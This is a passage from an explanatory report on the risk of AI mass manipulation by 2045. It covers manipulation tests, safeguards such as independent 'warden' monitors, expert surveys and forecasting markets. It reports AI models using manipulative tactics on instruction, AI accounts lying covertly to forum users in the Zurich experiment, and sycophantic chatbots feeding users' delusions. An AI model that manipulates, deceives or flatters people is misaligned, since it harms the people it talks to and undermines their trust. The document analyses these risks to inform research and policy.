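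In the policy conversations, the model used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, compared with 8.8% without that instruction. Yet it changed people's minds about equally often in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion, though this doesn't show that they made the model less persuasive. A company therefore can't judge how dangerous a model is by counting its manipulative replies.

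The chatbot did best on investment and worst on health, where it sometimes did no better than the flashcards. Results in India also differed from those in the two Western countries. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that the ranking of models by manipulativeness changed from task to task. So passing a test on British policy is weak evidence that a model would be safe as a financial adviser in Delhi.

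Google's tests are still the most thorough any company has publicly described. But each participant had only one conversation, so the tests can't detect an AI that gains influence over months of use. The researchers didn't test companionship or romance either. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

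### When the persuader controls the chatbot

All of these protections are easier to apply to a swindler or a political campaign than to the owner of a popular chatbot. Google's framework, for example, defines misuse as harm by "threat actors" who use its models. It says background checks and limits on access are enough to deal with employees who might misuse the models. Those measures could stop a rogue engineer, but not a decision by the company's management.

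| Protection | Outcome it bears on most | If the controller is the persuader |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" label | None, on present evidence | Fails |
| Disclosure of instructions | Mass influence | Fails unless outsiders can check the instructions |
| General warning | Mass influence | Can work if somebody else gives it |
| Flags based on the chatbot's plans | Severe individual harm | Fails, because the controller also controls the flags |
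| Warden | Severe individual harm | Can work if someone else runs it |
| Article 5 | Severe individual harm | Can punish a company that a regulator catches |
| Companion-chatbot laws | Severe individual harm | Do little about a deliberate slant |
| EU code and companies' own thresholds | Mass influence | Mostly fail, since the company does the testing |

A warden from a rival company, or one running on the user's own computer, is the most promising defence against a dishonest chatbot company. But it would be better at catching high-pressure persuasion than subtle bias, which may show up only when someone compares thousands of answers. Outside audits like the one Princeton researchers ran during the 2026 midterms are better suited to detecting subtle bias. Users would also need to trust the warden, which could be biased too.

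Warnings may also do little for someone who is already developing a delusion, as Eugene Torres was. None of these experiments included people at risk of psychosis. Friends who notice that something is wrong and less sycophantic models would probably help more.

Governments are the hardest manipulators to protect people against. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government that wanted to control its citizens' beliefs could repeal any law that prevented this. It could also ban foreign wardens and keep warnings about its own chatbot out of schools and newspapers. Belief control would probably require that kind of power, and none of these protections would do much against a government that had it. People there would depend on older defences, such as foreign news, private conversation and checking the chatbot's claims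 against their own experience.

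## What have experts and forecasters said about the risk?

No forecasting platform appears to have a public question on whether AI will brainwash or manipulate large numbers of people by 2045. Most AI researchers say manipulation worries them, but surveys have asked how much concern it deserves, not how likely it is. The closest thing to a probability is a set of forecasts about a safety rating that OpenAI has since abolished. Several famous people have also made predictions, mostly without a date or a number.

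Expert opinion is therefore little help in forecasting brainwashing. It is more useful for forecasting how capable AI will be by 2045, because others have checked forecasters' past predictions about AI progress.

### How worried researchers are

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. The survey asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. One scenario was "manipulation of large-scale public opinion trends", and 79% said it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

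AI Impacts, which runs the survey, repeated it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the new figures on researchers' concern.

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern, 2023 | The same, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information | 86% | 83% |
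| Manipulation of public opinion on a large scale | 79% | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | 69–72% |

The results of the two rounds are close, so opinion probably hadn't changed much. In the later round, only 46% were as concerned about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals, so more researchers worry about people using AI to manipulate each other than about AI pursuing its own aims.

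As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, these answers don't show whether respondents thought a scenario was likely, disastrous or both. The 79% is therefore compatible with almost any probability of mass influence. A researcher who is 90% sure that governments will flood social media with AI accounts, to little effect, could reasonably choose "substantial concern", and so could one who sees a 2% chance of a propaganda state that lasts for centuries. The wording also doesn't specify whether the manipulation has to work. If attempts count, it has already happened, since OpenAI has been catching covert influence operations since 2024.

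Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it, made a similar complaint about its questions on human extinction. He told *Scientific American* that the scenarios didn't make clear what the AI could do or when ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks"). Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern. Both have a point, because a rating of concern can help a government decide what research to fund, but nobody can convert it into a probability.

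The public is worried too. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), almost 40% of Americans were "extremely concerned" that someone would use realistic AI fakes to manipulate an election, the highest share for any of eight worries about AI. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that inaccurate information was among the most pressing concerns of both AI practitioners and the public. These surveys are mostly about fake content, though, which voters can see without believing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that public concern stayed high even though academics disagreed about whether such manipulation works.

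In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to estimate probabilities for 24 risks from AI. Their study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the group answered and then revise their views. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), sophisticated false information was among the five risks the experts expected to do the most severe harm. But it wasn't among the five risks that stayed above 10% when they assumed reasonable precautions.

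These probabilities aren't forecasts of brainwashing either. They are for a catastrophe, which here meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. False information could cause one through fraud or a bank run without changing anyone's deeper beliefs, and a company could shift the political views of a tenth of its users without causing any deaths or financial losses.

### Forecasts of a rating that no longer exists

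In December 2023 OpenAI began rating its models' persuasiveness as low, medium, high or critical. "High" meant a model could write content as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent". "Critical" meant it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interests, which is much closer to belief control. The forecasts below are all about the "high" level.

A year later, when the rating was medium, people on the forecasting site Metaculus began estimating the chance that OpenAI would report a high rating by the end of 2025. The site shows a "community prediction", a kind of median of everyone's forecasts. The newsletter AI Digest asked nearly the same question in a survey of 421 people. Epoch AI, a research organisation, later scored their answers.

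| Who made the forecast | Number of people | Chance of a "high" rating by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, earlier | 8 | 40% |
| Metaculus users, later | 11 | 52% |
| A Harvard student group on AI safety, February 2025 | 10 | 41% |
| AI Digest's survey | Up to 421 | 40% |

The first two rows show the same question at different times. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) shows how unstable an estimate from a tiny sample is, because it rose by 12 points while three more people joined. If eight people answer 20, 30, 35, 40, 40, 50, 55 and 60, their median is 40. If three newcomers then answer 60, 65 and 70, the median rises to 50, although none of the first eight has changed their mind. The Harvard group's copy of the question was open for only eight days, and its members may have thought alike. The larger survey is better evidence,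 and the agreement around 40% is mildly reassuring, but people who follow AI forecasting also read one another, so their estimates may not be independent.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so it could no longer report the rating. The survey's organisers resolved their question as "N/A", which means the 40% forecast can't be checked against an outcome.

Even a clear result would have depended as much on OpenAI's testing and reporting as on AI's abilities. For the answer to be yes, a model had to be that persuasive, OpenAI's tests had to detect it, and OpenAI had to publish the result. Someone who gave those steps probabilities of 70%, 80% and 75% would put the chance of a yes at 42% (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75), despite thinking that very persuasive AI was more likely than not. The deadline was also twenty years before 2045, so we could have learned little about that year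 from the answer.

### What the 19% on Manifold means

On Manifold, people bet play money on future events. In the market *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first*, traders gave persuasion a 19% chance of being first among six dangerous AI abilities from OpenAI's framework. They gave advanced machine-learning research 23%, hacking and weapons a combined 43%, and 15% to AI reaching none of the thresholds by 2030.

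The 19% is the chance that AI reaches the persuasion threshold before any of the others. AI could also reach another threshold first and become this persuasive later. The prices therefore imply only that the chance of AI reaching the persuasion threshold by 2030 is at least 19% and at most 85%, since there is a 15% chance that it reaches none of the thresholds by then. That range is too wide to be of much use, and the market implies no upper limit for 2045.

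OpenAI has since raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to high, according to Epoch AI. If the market's creator accepts that a weapons threshold was crossed first, the chance of persuasion being first falls to zero, even though AI hasn't become less persuasive.

The creator also had to judge what counts as a "country-wide change agent". One trader was tempted to argue that AI had already met the standard, on the grounds that human propaganda had never swayed an election either.

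Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Will people regularly trust AI systems to "know best"* is closer to the subject of brainwashing. Traders gave an 80% chance that, by 2030, people will regularly believe an AI's answer even when it seems unreasonable, because they assume the AI knows best. But only a handful of people had traded, and the creator planned to settle the question mostly on "vibes". The wording is too loose for the 80% to mean much, although a randomised trial could measure this kind of trust quite well.

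### What prominent people expect

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in October 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it had superhuman general intelligence, and that this could lead to very strange outcomes. He gave no reasons or date. The 2026 experiments, in which AI beat champion debaters, partly support his prediction, at least for typed conversations about policy. Strange outcomes have not yet appeared on a large scale, except perhaps the delusions of some chatbot users, which are due more to flattery than to superhuman argument.

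Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave two reasons in 2023 interviews why AI could manipulate people. He said that AI has learned from every novel and from all of Machiavelli, so it will know how people manipulate each other. He also said that something much cleverer than us could handle us the way a parent handles a toddler, by asking whether he wants peas or cauliflower when he doesn't have to eat either.

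The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because reading about manipulation is no substitute for testing what works on real people. The second is stronger, but the parent's trick depends on controlling the menu as well as on being clever. A toddler who could get food elsewhere would be harder to fool. Similarly, propaganda has historically had the most effect where one side controlled what people heard.

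Elon Musk posted on 19 October 2026 that "so many people are going to get one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences", and that he might be one of them. In gaming slang, to "one-shot" someone is to defeat them with a single attack. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) points out that he offered no evidence and described no actual case. His post is a weak basis for a forecast, and the evidence so far is against a single conversation having that much effect. One conversation with the best AI of 2026 left a shift of about 2 points after several months.

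All three know a lot about AI, and Altman and Musk also run companies that sell it. Talk of superhuman persuasion could attract investors, but it could just as well attract regulators, so their interests don't clearly explain what they said. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote more cautiously in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that if AI can out-persuade people, whoever controls it can change society. For mass influence, this holds only if they can also get people to listen.

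Linch (2026) gives the most detailed judgement in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought. The article sorts persuasive ability into four levels: the median person, the median professional at their own job, the best humans (such as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion), and superhuman. Linch's best guess is that current AI falls between the first and second levels.

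Linch accepts that AI has beaten professional canvassers, but uses a very broad definition of persuasion, which includes building relationships, capturing attention and inventing new ideologies. Linch also gives more weight to how little AI persuasion has visibly achieved outside experiments.

One comparison in the article suggests that experiments can underestimate how persuasive AI is. When OpenAI had paid raters compare GPT-4o's written arguments with human ones from r/ChangeMyView, the model ranked at about the 78th percentile. In the covert Zurich experiment on the forum itself, it reached the 98th. If persuasive skill is roughly bell-shaped, those results are 0.8 and 2.1 standard deviations above the average. They aren't strictly comparable, because raters judged the arguments in one case and forum users awarded deltas in the other. Linch considers the Zurich accounts' lies a strength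 of the experiment, since a real manipulator would lie too.

Linch's placement is reasonable as an average, but it obscures important differences between settings. AI is clearly more persuasive than the median professional in a typed conversation on policy. There is almost no evidence on how it compares over years of friendship or in founding a religion. The low rating for real-world effects also depends on campaigns that hardly anyone has measured.

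Felix Simon and the misinformation researcher Sacha Altay are more sceptical. In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), written with Hugo Mercier, they argued that fears about generative AI were overblown. They said people already had access to far more false stories than they wanted to read, so producing more would change little. Better-looking fakes would also add little, because crude ones already convinced people inclined to believe them. They also doubted that tailoring messages to individuals would make them much more persuasive.

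Their predictions have held up fairly well. The 2024 elections passed without the expected flood of effective deepfakes, and personal information later turned out to add less than half a point to a chatbot's effect. The *International AI Safety Report* says that studies generally found fake news consumption to be limited and concentrated in particular groups, though it warns that this doesn't prove people are resilient. However, the 2023 article was mainly about content that people come across, which differs from a chatbot they consult every day. Simon now relies mostly on the attention argument. The three sceptics share much of their reasoning, so their agreement shouldn't count as three separate opinions.

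### Experts in AI and experts in people

A forecast of AI persuasion has to cover both what the AI can do and how people will respond. The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys know a lot about AI's capabilities, but someone who designs training methods has no special knowledge of why canvassers fail to change votes or why converts leave a sect. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents may lack forecasting skill and expertise in "non-technical factors".

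Political scientists and psychologists, by contrast, know that persuasion has usually had small effects, and many expected the same of AI. They had less reason to foresee that chatbots would outperform champion debaters within about three years.

The results may also depend on who chose to answer. In the 2023 survey, 15% of the people invited took part, and in the next one about 10% did. The journal version of the 2023 study, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that most groups responded at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring. But within each group, people who find AI risk important could still be more likely to answer. Portfolio adds that staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in the later survey, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it drew its sample from.

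Wording can matter more than any of this. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other rare events. The same could happen with estimates of belief control, which is also an extreme and unfamiliar outcome. Someone who says "5%" without having compared it with anything may mean only "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

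A better question would name the outcome, the deadline and the evidence, such as "By the end of 2045, will a randomised study show that a chatbot used by at least a million people shifted a chosen belief in a tenth of its users for six months?" Forecasters who disagreed would then be disagreeing about the same thing. The question would miss any manipulation that nobody studied, so the forecast would be a lower bound on the probability of mass influence.

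### How accurate forecasters have been

No forecaster has a track record on AI persuasion, because the one question that could have tested their forecasts had no valid answer. Epoch AI did score the same people's forecasts on other questions about the end of 2025 from AI Digest's survey.

| What they forecast | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
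| Fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the tests of ability. They did much worse on revenue, which they underestimated by almost half, and on public concern, which they overestimated about threefold. Epoch AI suggests that they had poorer data on these effects on society. Belief change is also an effect on society, and the data on it are even poorer.

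Their forecasts of OpenAI's other ratings are the closest comparison. They gave a 60% chance of a rise in the rating for cybersecurity, 30% for weapons and 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously. All three rose. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, where a lower score is better:

(0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²) / 3 = 0.26

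These forecasters did no better than someone who answered 50% every time, who would have scored 0.25, and all their errors came from expecting too little. Three related questions are weak evidence, but they give some reason to think that 40% was too low a forecast of AI's ability to persuade.

These people already expected unusually fast AI progress. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Even so, the AI companies' revenue grew nearly twice as much as the group had expected.

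The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a better test, because it included superforecasters, people with proven records in earlier forecasting contests. "Persuasion" in the name refers to participants persuading one another, not to persuasion by AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the questions.

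The two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, this included progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts.

Forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities, so new forecasts should assume faster progress in those abilities, such as how soon a chatbot will argue as well in speech as it does in writing. That error isn't a reason to raise forecasts of how people will respond, because nothing in the forecasters' record suggests that they underestimated how easily people change their minds. When AI Digest's respondents had to predict a shift in public opinion, they expected a much larger one than occurred.

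The two groups performed equally well, which also weakens the complaint about expertise. If superforecasters can match specialists on technical questions, people who don't study persuasion might make reasonably good forecasts about it, provided they have a clear question and the evidence.

### Where AI might be by 2045

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters. In April and May 2026 it asked them about an AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for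 its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

Both dates fall just after 2045, but they leave a substantial chance that it happens sooner. If such AI arrives this century, experts put a 25% chance on its arriving by 2039 and 50% by 2050. A straight line between those points gives about 39% by 2045. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it arrives at all gives about 31%. This figure is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers, but it is a fair reading of the experts' view.

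Differently worded questions produce very different dates. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For machines that can do every *occupation*, the date was 2098. The two should mean nearly the same thing, yet 2045 is three years after the first date and 53 years before the second. The answer format also matters. In the 2023 survey, people who named a year for a 50% chance put human-level AI 17 years away, while the estimate from people who gave probabilities for fixed years was 34 years.

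Forecasts of when AI will be able to do every task have mostly moved closer. The median in the AI Impacts surveys was 2061 in 2016, about 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the same shift and warns that framing, selection and anchoring on earlier numbers affect all such surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids part of the problem by surveying the same panel repeatedly.

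That panel may still be too cautious. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR reported that a preview of an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours at the same success rate. This result and the earlier underestimates are a reason to put the chance of such AI by 2045 well above 31%, perhaps above 50%.

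Reaching the milestone wouldn't by itself make brainwashing possible. An AI that beat 90% of professionals in every non-physical job would be a better salesperson, therapist and campaign strategist than nearly all of them. But excellent salespeople and therapists can't set their clients' beliefs at will. AI also became better than professional canvassers at typed persuasion years before 2047 or 2050, so neither date is a good estimate of when the danger begins.

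The panel also made some broader judgements about the 20 years to 2046. About 58% of experts expected AI to make Americans better at difficult decisions, so they probably don't expect it to take over people's judgement. Only 37% of the public agreed that decision-making would improve. But 68% of experts expected people to get worse at forming meaningful relationships. If they are right, more people may lack friends who would tell them when a chatbot is wrong.

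In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, a single event caused by AI would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage. The experts were mostly thinking of infrastructure failures and cyberattacks. The published results include no forecast of mass persuasion.

The forecast most relevant to belief control is about governments, because only they could ban rival chatbots. The median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. Forecasters who expected a larger number of authoritarian states pointed to AI's uses in surveillance, censorship and repression.
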